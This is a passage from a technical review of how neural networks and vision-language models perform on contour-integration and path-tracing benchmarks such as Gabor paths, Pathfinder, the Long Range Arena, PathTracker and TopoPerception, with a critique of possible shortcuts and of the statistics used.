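They first made saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. Their method works backwards from the "contour present" output, layer by layer, and discards negative contributions. The maps highlighted the path elements more than the background when the classifier was attached after the last convolutional layer, where accuracy was 91.5%, but hardly did so when it was attached to the second convolutional layer, where accuracy was 59.6%. The deeper network therefore probably did not rely on something unrelated to the path, such as an artefact near the border. But a program that compared only neighbouring elements would also be sensitive to the path, because most of the aligned neighbours are there.

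The path elements might also stand out in the maps because of their unusual positions. To test this, the researchers compared the two images in each pair. The network was more sensitive to the 12 elements when they were aligned than when they were randomly oriented in the same positions. Position alone therefore can't explain the maps, although it may still help the network find the path.

Another possible shortcut is to look for elements that are close together and have similar orientations, whether or not they line up. Three parallel bars side by side would satisfy this rule without forming a path. Doshi and colleagues shifted each path element by up to 8 pixels at right angles to the path. The elements kept their orientations and stayed close together, but they no longer followed one line. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew and was near chance at 8 pixels, so the network needs more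 than nearness and similar orientation. The result also counts against a simple tally of orientations over the whole image, because the shift would not change that tally.

Finally, the researchers built four versions of AlexNet with small receptive fields, called PinholeNets. These had the same number of layers and filters per layer, but different filter sizes and step sizes, and no pooling between the convolutional layers. The researchers trained them on ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on the contour task with the classifier attached to the last convolutional layer.

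| Network | Receptive field in that layer | ImageNet accuracy | Contour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P11 | 11 pixels | 46% | 52% |
| P17 | 17 pixels | 49% | 57% |
| P31 | 31 pixels | 54% | 62% |
| P33 | 33 pixels | 54% | 71% |
| AlexNet, half the usual ImageNet training | 195 pixels | 50% | 89% |
| AlexNet | 195 pixels | about 56% | 89% |

The half-trained AlexNet shows that better object recognition doesn't explain the gap. Large receptive fields at the top of the network weren't enough to close it either. When the researchers attached the classifier to a fully connected layer, which receives input from the whole image, P11 and P17 continued to do poorly, and P31 and P33 improved but still did worse than AlexNet. *Feedforward Neural Networks can capture Human-like Perceptual and Behavioral Signatures* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also tested BagNets,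 which had done well on closed and open outlines but failed on the Gabor paths under every training regime.

The PinholeNet results rule out an easy solution based on very small patches. P17's 57% accuracy is slightly better than guessing, even though its receptive fields hold at most one element. This could be because straight paths tend to point at the centre, which the classifier can exploit because it has separate weights for each place in the image.

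### Counting aligned pairs

None of these checks shows that the network links all 12 elements. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, and it adapts the earlier example of counting aligned pairs to these displays.

A 16-by-16 grid has 930 pairs of neighbours: 240 horizontal, 240 vertical and 450 diagonal. A pair is aligned if both elements point within 10 degrees of the line that joins them. A randomly oriented element does so with probability 20/180, or 1/9, so a pair is aligned by chance with probability 1/81. A non-target image then has 930/81 ≈ 11.5 aligned pairs on average, with a standard deviation of √(930 × 1/81 × 80/81) ≈ 3.4.

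A straight path of 12 elements adds about 11 aligned pairs, bringing the average to about 22.5. If the program answers "target" whenever it counts more than 17 pairs, the cut-off is about 1.6 standard deviations from either average, and the program is right roughly 94% of the time.

This assumes that the program measures every position and orientation exactly, that successive path elements always lie in neighbouring cells, that chance pairs are independent, and that the path is straight. AlexNet's test included sharply curved paths, so the closeness to its 94.3% is a coincidence.

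Curvature reduces the number of aligned pairs because the line joining two successive path elements splits the turn between them equally, so each element is tilted from that line by half the turn. At a path angle of 15 degrees, about three quarters of the 11 pairs still qualify as aligned, but at 30 degrees hardly any do. Widening the tolerance to 20 degrees would make them qualify again, but would also quadruple the number of chance pairs to 46 and reduce accuracy to about 79%.

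Counting more selectively avoids most of this loss. At a path angle of 30 degrees, the two elements of a pair are tilted 10 to 20 degrees off the line joining them, in opposite directions. Fewer than six pairs per image have this arrangement by chance, so a program that counted only pairs with this arrangement would be right almost 99% of the time. With a separate counter for each degree of bend, a program could in principle match AlexNet on the whole set without following a path beyond two elements. It is unclear whether a network can measure orientations precisely enough to do this.

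The PinholeNet result doesn't show whether the task requires joining 12 elements or only comparing two. Neighbouring elements are about 32 pixels apart and 16 pixels wide, so a patch must be up to 48 pixels wide to contain both. The largest PinholeNet has a receptive field of only 33 pixels, which often covers just the inner parts of two elements, so it should do badly either way. Networks with receptive fields of 50, 80 and 110 pixels would be more informative. If accuracy levelled off at 50 pixels, pairs would be enough. If it kept rising, the network would be benefiting from longer chains.

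The displacement test may be more informative, depending on which way the elements moved. If two neighbours move 8 pixels to opposite sides, the line joining them turns by about 27 degrees and the pair is no longer aligned. If the sides alternate along the path, no aligned pairs remain, and a pair counter would fail just as the network did. If each element moves to a random side, about half of the pairs move to the same side and stay aligned. A pair counter would then still be right almost 80% of the time on straight paths, so a score near chance would be evidence that the network does not count pairs. Doshi and colleagues describe the local alignment at 8 pixels as "completely disrupted", which fits alternating sides better than random ones.

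### How much integration the task requires

Doshi and colleagues write that their design requires "integration across the aligned co-circular elements". The pair count suggests a weaker requirement. An observer has to compare an element's orientation with the direction to its neighbour, and no position cue can replace that comparison. But the observer doesn't have to register that the aligned pairs form one chain, because counting aligned pairs would give the same total if the eleven pairs were scattered over the display.

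A unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has a receptive field 195 pixels wide, which is wide enough to cover about six elements of a straight path. It is not known how many of those elements the unit combines.

People may not build a complete contour in this task either. Phillips and Kellman (2025), in *Path Integration Reflects an Intermediate Representation in Contour Perception*, point out that people who detect a path of Gabor elements don't see an illusory line along it, although similar geometry produces such lines in other displays. According to *Contours in noise*, a short string of aligned elements acts as a cue to further elements on the same path. If so, detection might begin with a few elements and extend to the rest only when there is time or need.

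Two other studies used interventions that could reveal which elements a network combines. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) examined vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and exchange information between them through attention heads. They slid one patch of a coloured blob's outline in and out of line with its neighbours. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, gave the patch the most weight when the outline was continuous, and much less when the same patch was rotated. They then replaced the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average. In many of the models, this made it harder to read out whether two patches belonged to the same blob, more so for intact blobs than for scrambled ones.

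This is better evidence that the network uses the suspected mechanism than a saliency map, because it changes the mechanism and measures the effect. But the heads respond to continuity between neighbouring patches, so they are closer to pair detectors than to contour detectors. Doshi and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on photographs, without fine-tuning, reached only 58% on the Gabor paths. That result may be compatible with the existence of such heads, because the classifier in that test received only the network's summary of the whole image, which may omit the heads' information about individual patches.

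The other intervention tests more than pairs of segments. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. They gave it a contour made of segments with one segment hidden, then rotated five segments farther from the gap by 15 to 90 degrees. The two segments next to the gap stayed the same, so a program that used only those two would have produced the same reconstruction every time. The network's reconstruction changed, and in the examples shown it was often weaker or more diffuse when the distant segments were out of line.

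This experiment provides example images but no measured effect, and the network's task was to complete a contour rather than detect one. Opening more gaps in a distant part of an irregular outline had no simple effect. Still, the method would suit AlexNet well. One could keep a few neighbouring path elements aligned, rotate only the distant ones, and measure how much the response to the unchanged elements drops.

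### Comparison with people

Doshi and colleagues also tested people on 1,000 matched pairs of images with path angles from 15 to 75 degrees. The two images appeared one after the other for half a second each, and people had to say which contained the path. The researchers rotated the images differently so that people couldn't just look for what had changed. They analysed data from 78 of the 108 participants, leaving out those with unusual accuracy or patterns of results. Including everyone made almost no difference.

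People found nearly straight paths easily and did worse as curvature increased. The network trained on all curvatures did not show this decline and did better than people on the sharpest curves. The difference between its outputs for the two images in a pair correlated only weakly with the share of people who got that pair right (r = 0.19).

The researchers then fine-tuned 16 new networks, each on a single path angle between 0 and 30 degrees. Agreement with people peaked at 20 degrees (r = 0.77), and that network's accuracy declined with curvature much as people's did. Training at 60 or 75 degrees gave negative correlations, so those networks responded most strongly to the paths that people found hardest. None of the networks were trained on people's answers. The earlier version of the study, with 46 participants, found a peak of about 0.70 at 18 degrees, so the peak at gentle curves is probably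 not due to chance.

The researchers compare the 0.77 with a ceiling of 0.786, which is too low and makes the match look almost perfect. The 0.786 is the reliability of the human scores, an estimate of how well the averages of two equally large groups of people would correlate. Both averages contain noise because only about 16 people saw each pair. A network's output has no such noise, so a perfect model could reach the square root of the reliability, about 0.89. By that standard, the network leaves about a quarter of the reliable variation unexplained.

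Much of the agreement could also come from curvature alone. Any program that does worse on sharply curved paths will correlate with people across a set that ranges from 15 to 75 degrees. Watt, Ledgeway and Dakin (2008) raised the earlier objection to such evidence in *Families of models for gabor paths demonstrate the importance of spatial adjacency*. They found that several quite different models fitted people's tolerance for curvature, including some that linked elements to any nearby neighbour, whatever its orientation. The pattern came mainly from accidental contours in the random background, which affect every model.

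A pair counter would show the decline too. With a tolerance of 20 degrees, it would find all 11 path pairs at path angles of 15 and 30 degrees, about three at 45 degrees, and none beyond chance at 60 or 75. It would do very well at small angles in this experiment because the two images being compared have the same background, so most of the chance pairs cancel when the program compares the totals.

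Agreement on individual images is a stricter test than agreement on average accuracy. Two observers who are each right on 75% of 48 displays will give the same answer on about 30 of them if their errors are independent (0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%). If they agree on many more, they must be making errors on the same displays. *Optimality of Human Contour Integration* (Ernst, Mandon and colleagues, 2012) measures this with a score on which 0.5 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce. Pairs of people scored between 0.62 and 0.72. The paper's ideal program was more accurate than people but agreed with them hardly more than their accuracies alone would predict.

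Many versions of the association-field model matched or exceeded people's accuracy, but only a few came close on agreement on single images, so that measure ruled out versions that accuracy could not. The best version used a single association field for all displays and gave less weight to elements far from the point where people fixed their eyes. Changing only the field or only the weighting was not enough.

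The agreement is only limited evidence of mechanism. Part of it came from the contour's position on the screen, which has nothing to do with how an observer joins elements. The successful model also computes its estimate for a whole contour by multiplying link strengths between pairs of elements along a chain, so the data don't require any rule about shape beyond pairs.

The correlation between Doshi and colleagues' network and people would be more revealing if it were calculated among paths of the same angle, because people's accuracy varied a lot within each angle and curvature can't explain that variation. A pair counter could also be tested on the same 1,000 pairs. If it predicted people's errors at a given angle as well as the network does, the network's agreement with people would be no evidence that either joins more than two elements at a time.

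## Path-tracing benchmarks: Pathfinder and the Long Range Arena

Counting aligned pairs works on Gabor displays because only the target displays contain a path. It would not work if every image contained the same kinds of path and the task were to decide which points a path joins. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced such a task, Pathfinder, in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*. Each image shows two white circles among many dashed curves, and the observer must decide whether one curve joins the circles. The curves have no fixed overall shape (*Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, 2019), so knowledge of familiar objects doesn't help.

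### How the two kinds of image differ

A Pathfinder image is 150 pixels wide and contains 150 short bars, or "paddles". Two target paths have k paddles each, and the remaining paddles form distractor paths a third as long. The task comes in three versions, with k = 6, 9 and 14. Two circles mark both ends of one target path in a connected image, or one end of each target path in an unconnected image.

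The program builds each path one paddle at a time. The probability of a turn is proportional to the cosine of c times its angle, where c sets the stiffness of the path. With c = 1, half of the turns are 30 degrees or less and none exceeds 90. The program rejects any paddle that comes too close to another, and it extends the two target paths alternately so that neither takes up space the other needs.

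| Property | Connected against unconnected images |
|---|---|
| Number of paddles | Equal in every image |
| Number and length of target paths | Equal in every image |
| Circles, and target-path ends without a circle | Two of each in every image |
| Aligned neighbouring paddles | Equal on average |
| Distance between the circles | Only roughly controlled |
| Direction in which a path leaves its circle | Not controlled |

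The supplement to *Learning long-range spatial dependencies* argues that this design prevents "any" shortcut, such as looking for a loose end or a lone circle. The design blocks those two shortcuts and every measurement that ignores the circles, because the two kinds of image differ only in the circles' positions. However, a shortcut could still use information in those positions.

Linsley and colleagues were aware of one such cue, the distance between the circles. If the program placed the target paths anywhere, the circles would usually lie further apart in unconnected images. The program therefore starts the two paths at opposite points of an invisible circle, which keeps the paths close together.

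This reduces the difference but may not remove it. Let D be the diameter of the invisible circle and R² the average squared distance between the two ends of a path. In connected images, the average squared distance between the marked points is R². Suppose unconnected images mark a random end of each path and the paths run in independent directions. Then a quarter of these images mark both starting ends (average squared distance D²), half mark one starting end and one far end (D² + R²), and a quarter mark both far ends (D² + 2R²). The overall average is D² + R², so the marked points still tend to be further apart in unconnected images. If D is half of R, the typical distance is about 12% larger. A cue-only baseline given just the coordinates of the two circles would measure how much this difference helps.

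Direction may be a stronger cue. A path that joins two circles tends to leave each roughly towards the other. By a rough estimate, a program that checked only the direction of the first paddle at one circle would be right nearly three quarters of the time with six-paddle paths and about two thirds with 14-paddle paths. This estimate assumes that c = 1 and that paths in unconnected images leave their circles in random directions. In practice the cue is probably weaker, because a path marked at its far end leads back towards the start of the other target path. Still, the program compares distant parts of the image without following any path, and its accuracy falls as paths get longer.

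### The original results

Linsley and colleagues generated a million images for each path length and trained networks on 90% of them. The feedforward networks in their main comparison had one, three or five layers after a shared input stage, with filters 10, 15 or 20 pixels wide.

The one-layer networks did best on six-paddle paths and were at chance on longer ones. All the three-layer networks except those with the smallest filters could handle nine-paddle paths. Of the five-layer networks, only the one with the largest filters came close to solving the 14-paddle version.

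This pattern partly reflects the size of each network's receptive field. If no layer shrinks the image, five layers of 20-pixel filters after the 7-pixel input filters give a receptive field of 7 + 5 × 19 = 102 pixels. With 10-pixel filters, it is 52 pixels. But receptive field size can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have receptive fields larger than these images and neither solved the hardest version, while ResNet-152 did.

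The researchers' own network, the hGRU, has a single recurrent layer whose units repeatedly exchange signals with their neighbours, like the association-field models described earlier. With eight rounds of exchange, its accuracy hardly fell as paths grew longer. It needed about four rounds for paths of six paddles, six rounds for nine paddles and eight rounds for 14 paddles. Tracing a path outwards from a circle would produce this pattern, but a rule that compared the circles' positions would also need more rounds when the circles were further apart.

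Linsley and colleagues concluded that they had diagnosed "a computational deficiency of feedforward networks", but their results support a more limited conclusion about efficiency. Four feedforward networks, ResNet-152 and three designed to label individual pixels, also solved the task, though they needed between 200 and about 1,000 times as many parameters as the hGRU. Training was also short, with two passes through the images for most networks and four for the largest. Later work on the same task suggests that some of the failures might have disappeared with longer training.

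### The image as a sequence of pixels

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, let every element of a sequence draw on every other element. The computation this takes grows with the square of the sequence length, so researchers have proposed many variants that need less. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) compared ten of them on six tasks with long inputs, two of which are versions of Pathfinder.

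In the Long Range Arena versions of Pathfinder, the network receives the pixels row by row as one sequence. The standard images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each sequence has 1,024 pixels. The larger version, Path-X, uses images of 128 by 128 pixels, so its sequences are 16 times as long and contain 256 times as many pairs of pixels. The rules forbid telling the network how the pixels were arranged. In the standard images, each pixel is 32 positions away from the one directly below it, so the network must learn the layout of the image before it can trace a path.

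The 11 models in the comparison, including the standard Transformer, averaged 72% on Pathfinder, and the best reached 77%. None did better than guessing on Path-X. Tay and colleagues attributed this failure to the extreme length of the Path-X sequences, since the two tasks were otherwise essentially the same. Many researchers took the Transformer's low scores across the Long Range Arena as a reason to develop other architectures. One of these, S4, keeps a running summary as it moves through the sequence, and it reached 94% on Pathfinder and 96% on Path-X.

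Tay and colleagues also tried to show that their tasks require distant information. They measured the average distance between the elements that a trained Transformer combined, and called it the "required attention span". This average describes the distances one network used, which may differ from those the task requires. On Pathfinder, that network was right only 71% of the time, so the way it combined elements is a poor guide to how to solve the task. Tay and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a better model might need only shorter ranges.

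### Better training removed most of the gap

The arena's rules excluded pretraining. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, used pretraining but added no data. They hid half of the pixels in the task's own training images, trained the network to fill them in, and then trained it on the original question. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, skipped pretraining and added the benchmark's easy and intermediate Pathfinder images to the hard ones normally used for training.

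| Transformer | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues' original | 71.4% | Chance |
| Same configuration, pretrained on the task's images | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Amos and colleagues' improved version, no pretraining | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| The improved version with pretraining | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| Miralles-González and colleagues' version with easier images added | 96.3% | Not tested |

The second row is the most informative because Amos and colleagues raised Path-X accuracy from chance to 88% while keeping the original configuration. The architecture could therefore represent a good solution that the original training had not found. Filling in hidden pixels probably taught the network which positions were neighbours and how dashed lines continue.

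The improved version differed in size and used rotary embeddings, which encode the relative positions of elements. It did well on Path-X without pretraining, so sequence length alone can't explain the original failure. On Pathfinder, Miralles-González and colleagues' network scored 67% without the added images and 96% with them. The amount of data may matter too. According to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), the arena's Pathfinder set has 160,000 training images, while Linsley and colleagues used 900,000 for each path length.

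### Which tasks can short-range networks solve?

Miralles-González and colleagues also tested whether the arena measures long-range ability. They trained convolutional networks whose filters covered only a few neighbouring positions in the sequence and compared them with MEGA, the best model at the time.

| Task | Filter width 5 | Filter width 31 | Filter width 61 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews | 89.0% | 89.3% | 85.4% | 90.4% |
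| Matching documents | 90.3% | 89.5% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Classifying photographs | 46.6% | 79.8% | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| Nested arithmetic (ListOps) | 45.2% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Pathfinder | 51.8% | 51.2% | 72.3% | 96.0% |

Short-range networks nearly solve the two text tasks. With four layers of width-5 filters, each output depends on at most 17 characters, about three words, although the documents are thousands of characters long. The arithmetic task has a different shortcut because its answers are unevenly distributed. A program that uses only the outermost operation and picks the most common answer for that operation is right about 36% of the time, which is what the original Transformer scored.

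Pathfinder is not among the tasks that these networks solve, and Miralles-González and colleagues consider synthetic tasks like it the most resistant to short-range cues. They express the short-range network's score of 72.3% as 75% of MEGA's, but guessing gives 50%. The short-range network scored 22 points above chance, a little under half of MEGA's 46.

However, "short-range" means something unusual when an image is flattened into a sequence. Six layers with filters of width 31 reach 90 positions in each direction, which is less than three rows up or down. With a width of 61, they reach 180 positions, so each output depends on a strip about 11 rows high, a third of the image. The near-chance scores at smaller widths are therefore weak evidence of what a network could do with ordinary square patches. The width-31 network can cover a five-by-five patch, but an 11-by-11 patch requires the width-61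 network.

The 72.3% score also casts doubt on the original scores, which averaged 72%. The training sets differed, but the similar scores show that a model can do this well without combining information from the whole image. In Tay and colleagues' comparison, a Transformer that worked only within separate blocks of the sequence still scored 67%.

These results help explain why architectures that favour nearby elements do well in the arena. In *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) improved a Transformer's scores by building a preference for smoothness and nearby elements into its attention. Researchers still report arena results as evidence of long-range processing, as in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025). An average over all the tasks is weak evidence of this, because the text tasks count as much as Pathfinder.

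### PathTracker: following a moving dot

PathTracker applies the same idea to motion. In *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (2021), Linsley, Malik and colleagues describe short videos, 32 pixels wide, in which dots wander along smooth curves. A target dot starts inside a red marker, and the observer must decide whether it ends inside a blue one. Because the dots look identical, the observer can't recognise the target by its appearance in each frame. In negative videos, another dot ends inside the blue marker, so the presence of a dot there doesn't reveal the answer.

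As in Pathfinder, the marker positions may correlate with the label. The markers sit at the two ends of one trajectory in positive videos, and at the start of one trajectory and the end of another in negative videos. The distance between them could therefore differ between the two classes, especially in short videos, where a dot has little time to travel.

In *The Challenge of Appearance-Free Object Tracking with Feedforward Neural Networks*, Malik, Linsley and colleagues (2021) trained a standard video network, I3D, on many versions of the task. In 32-frame videos, it was right 94% of the time with one distractor and 81% with 26. In 128-frame videos, it reached only 58% and 56%. Adding distractors doesn't move the markers, so the drop from 94% to 81% must have another cause, such as confusion when dots cross. The network could still have relied partly on the markers to reach 81%.

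Linsley, Malik and colleagues tested 180 people, who did better than chance in every condition and about as well with 64 frames as with 32. Most of the convolutional networks matched people on 32-frame videos with 14 distractors, the number used in training. But the networks did worse with 25 distractors and with only one, even though a single distractor makes tracking easier. This suggests that they relied partly on the number of dots in the training videos. All these networks were much less accurate on 64-frame videos.

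The researchers' recurrent network, InT, matched people in all these conditions. Maps of its internal activity showed it following the target until another dot crossed its path, then following both. In another experiment, 90 people watched the same videos as the network, and its errors closely resembled theirs. As with the Gabor paths, this similarity is only limited evidence that the network and people use the same method.

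### Does one route make connected cases easier?

Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, object to mazes as a test of global perception. An observer can confirm that two points are connected by finding one route, but must explore every possible route to show that they aren't. They argue that this asymmetry reduces the need for global perception when the points are connected, introduces local shortcuts, and makes difficulty hard to control.

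In a branching maze, confirming that two points are connected can take fewer steps than ruling it out. Suppose 400 squares are accessible from the start and the shortest route to the goal covers 60 of them. An observer who happens to follow that route can confirm the connection after 60 squares, but would have to check all 400 if the goal were unreachable. The difference is usually smaller, because an observer who explores blindly would find the goal after about half of the squares on average.

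A short proof is still not a local cue, because the 60 squares may stretch across the whole maze and an observer has to follow them to the goal to know that they lead there. The objection is therefore more convincing as a point about difficulty than as evidence of a shortcut.

This asymmetry hardly applies to Pathfinder, where paths don't branch. An observer who starts at one circle follows k paddles and finds either the other circle or an end with no circle, so both answers take the same work. Some asymmetry returns when two paths pass so close to each other that it is unclear which paddle comes next. An observer who follows both candidates can answer "connected" as soon as one reaches the other circle, but must follow both to the end to answer "unconnected". The same applies to InT after two dots cross. An observer who accepts any candidate that reaches the goal will probably answer "connected"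 too often. Reporting accuracy separately for connected and unconnected images can reveal this bias.

### What a score supports

A low score reflects a network's training as well as its architecture. Amos and colleagues got the Transformer to succeed on Path-X, where it had seemed to lack the ability, by changing only its training. A failure is stronger evidence of an architectural limit if the same network, trained in several ways, solves short paths but still fails on long ones.

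On the arena's Pathfinder images, a score near 72% is no evidence of tracing, because a network limited to 11-row strips can reach it. A score of 96% is good evidence that the network combines information over larger distances, or at least combines it better than that baseline. It also rules out explanations based on the amount of line or the number of fragments, which are equal in Pathfinder by design. A network might still reach 96% by combining the circles' positions with the first few dashes at each end, although using the direction at only one circle should score well below that. The arena has no out-of-distribution test, as *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) notes, so it can't help detect this shortcut.

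A matched pair of images could test whether a network traces the path or uses such a rule. One could redraw a few dashes where the two target paths run close together, so that the paths exchange their far halves, much as Minsky and Papert rejoined the ends of their lines. The circles and the dashes around them would stay the same, but the correct answer would change. A network that traces the path should change its answer, while one that relies on the circles and their surroundings would give the same answer for both images.

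## Topological and fragmented-image tests of large pretrained models

The networks in the Pathfinder studies trained on many thousands of images from the same generator as the test images, so they could learn where the circles tend to lie. A *vision-language model*, such as GPT-4o, takes an image and a question and answers in words. Researchers usually test large pretrained models like this *zero-shot*, with no practice on the task and no feedback.

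A model that has never been given labelled amoeba images can't use one kind of shortcut, because it can't have learned that more short gaps mean "target", even if it counts the gaps perfectly.

Two other kinds of shortcut are possible. The question or the list of options may reveal the answer, or the image may contain a feature that the model's pretraining linked to an answer. In photographs, for example, crowded edges often belong to an object, so a model might report a hidden shape in the denser of two displays without prior exposure to the image set.

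Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish "semantic" shortcuts, which a single example is enough to reveal, from "statistical" ones, which show up only as regularities across many examples. They argue that zero-shot tests are mainly exposed to semantic shortcuts. That seems right, as long as nobody fine-tunes the model on the images, puts solved examples in the prompt, or includes the test set in later training data.

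In response to the last of these worries, TopoPerception argues that the number of possible images in its test grows too fast for memorising to help. Even its smallest grid, 7 by 7 points, has about 2 × 10¹⁹ spanning trees, the patterns used to make the images. But this doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut is a rule, which can be learned from a few thousand images and still work on new ones.

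### TopoPerception

To make an image, the program starts with a square grid of n × n points and picks a random *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all the points without forming a loop. Each point becomes a block of 3 by 3 pixels, with strips one pixel wide between the blocks and around the edge, like the walls of a maze. The image is therefore 4n + 1 pixels wide. The easiest level has n = 7 and images 29 pixels wide, and the next has n = 9 and a width of 37 pixels.

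The images fall into three topological classes. Every image comes with the same question and the same five options, so a model can't infer an image's class from the text. Options B, C and D are each correct for one class, and A and E are never correct. Each level has 300 images, 100 per class.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models at the easiest level. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

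| Model | Accuracy | Implied share of answers that were B, C or D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 59% |
| o3 | 12.0% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 92% |

They describe most of these scores as indistinguishable from random guessing, which would give 20%. But on 300 images, a model that picked each of the five options with equal probability would nearly always score between 15% and 25%, and four of the seven scores lie outside that range. The models were guessing unevenly, choosing some options more often than others (C for both Gemini models, A for o3) at about the same rate whichever class the image belonged to.

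If a model's answers don't depend on the image, its accuracy is a third of the share of its answers that are B, C or D. The last column of the table is calculated from the scores using this relationship. Under this assumption, o3 did worst because it often chose an option that was never correct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best because it hardly ever chose one.

This undermines the article's most surprising claim. Within each family, the model with stronger reasoning scored lower, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning in words may distort visual perception. But if none of the models' answers depended on the image, the scores can't rank the models by visual perception. The trend reflects how often each model chose A or E. Some differences, such as the gap of under three points between the two Gemini models, are also small enough to be noise.

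The failure is real, but its cause is uncertain. SigLIP, a common image encoder, splits its input into patches 14 pixels wide, so an image 29 pixels wide would span only about two patches in each direction unless it was enlarged first. Testing the same mazes at several magnifications, a kind of check Firestone recommends, would show whether their small size caused the failure.

### Does topology rule out shortcuts?

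Zhou and colleagues call TopoPerception "shortcut-free" because topological properties don't depend on local features. But local measurements can reveal some topological properties, such as the Euler number. In *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, Doroudi recalls a related result from Minsky and Papert's book, that a perceptron can decide whether a figure is connected if the figure is guaranteed to have no holes. Without holes, the Euler number equals the number of pieces.

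Whether this matters for TopoPerception depends on how its three classes differ. The article shows an example of each class but doesn't state how many pieces and holes each has. The table below therefore covers four kinds of figure that a designer could make by opening or closing passages in a maze on a 7-by-7 grid. It assumes that all 49 blocks are present, that blocks and passages are white, and that each passage is three pixels wide. The blocks then contribute 49 × 9 = 441 white pixels, and each passage adds 3.

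| Figure | Pieces | Holes | Euler number | Passages | White pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning tree | 1 | 0 | 1 | 48 | 585 |
| One passage closed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47 | 582 |
| One passage added | 1 | 1 | 0 | 49 | 588 |
| One closed, then one added within a piece | 2 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 585 |

If the classes were the first three figures, a count of two-by-two patterns would separate them perfectly. A count of white pixels would too, because it is always 588 minus three times the Euler number. The ink-adding program described at the start would therefore classify every image correctly.

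The first and last figures differ in pieces and holes, but they have the same Euler number and the same amount of white. To block counting, a designer could build all the classes this way, by moving passages instead of adding or removing them. Vilfan's result implies that no count of small patterns could then separate the classes for every possible figure, although one might still do better than chance on the figures that a particular program draws. The code and images are public, so anyone can check by training a simple classifier on the window counts.

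The chance-level scores on TopoPerception don't rule out a shortcut. They show only that seven models found neither the intended solution nor a shortcut. A difference of three white pixels in 585 would be useless to a model that hadn't learned to associate it with option B, but a classifier trained on labelled images could learn it easily. TopoPerception may therefore be safe for zero-shot testing but not for training.

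### Following a line

Line-tracing tests gave similar results for models from 2024 and 2025. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi et al. (2024) asked models to count the coloured paths between two stations on a simplified underground map. Accuracy ranged from about 31% to 58%. If each path has its own colour, a model can count the paths by checking which colours reach both stations, without following any line. The low scores suggest that the models did not do even this reliably.

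*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tests whether models can search smoothly along a continuous contour, compare two images, and jump from one clue to the next. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed these tests and barely beat guessing on two variants. *Visual Graph Arena* (Babaiee et al.) tests people and models on questions about paths and cycles in drawn graphs. People answered almost perfectly, while models had limited success.

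By September 2026, the emphasis had shifted to keeping track of topology while planning and acting. Microsoft's *MindTopo reveals VLMs' spatial reasoning abilities* describes a large gap between this and recognising topology in a still image. Recent models also still make ordinary perceptual errors. On a general test reported in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 62% of the counting questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 53%. We can't infer from either result how current models would do on TopoPerception's mazes.

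### Objects drawn in fragments

GPT-4o performed at chance on the mazes but almost as well as people on a test of fragmented objects. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, extracted the outlines of everyday objects from photographs and replaced them with separate elements. The elements were short segments pointing along the outline in one version and round dots, which the researchers call phosphenes, in the other. There were nine levels of fragmentation, from the maximum number of elements down to 12% of it.

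Fifty people, 25 per version, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. They chose one of 12 categories, such as boot, banana or sewing machine, so chance accuracy was 8%. The pictures grew more complete during the experiment, which might have let people learn the objects. Ten new participants who saw only the 100% level, the complete outlines and the photographs did equally well, so learning probably had little effect.

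The researchers tested 1,038 image networks in two ways. In the zero-shot test, which was possible for 621 of them, they translated the network's usual labels into the 12 categories. In the other, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features with 120 new fragmented pictures. Their fitted curves give roughly these accuracies, averaged over segments and dots:

| Elements shown | People | Networks with a trained classifier | Networks, zero-shot |
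|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

Most networks handled complete outlines and photographs well, so breaking up the outline caused their poor performance. Lonnqvist and colleagues write that at 35% the networks were barely above chance even with the extra classifier, but their curve shows these networks at about four times chance, still well behind people.

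The amount of training data predicted accuracy better than anything else (r = 0.81), and the type of network mattered much less. The researchers trained 514 of the networks themselves, on sets ranging from about 500 images to the whole of large collections, so the evidence doesn't rest only on comparing existing networks. The best networks were trained on billions of images.

The claim about contour integration depends on comparing segments with dots. People were more accurate with segments, and so were the networks on average. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy the "integration bias" and treat it as a measure of how well an observer joins contours.

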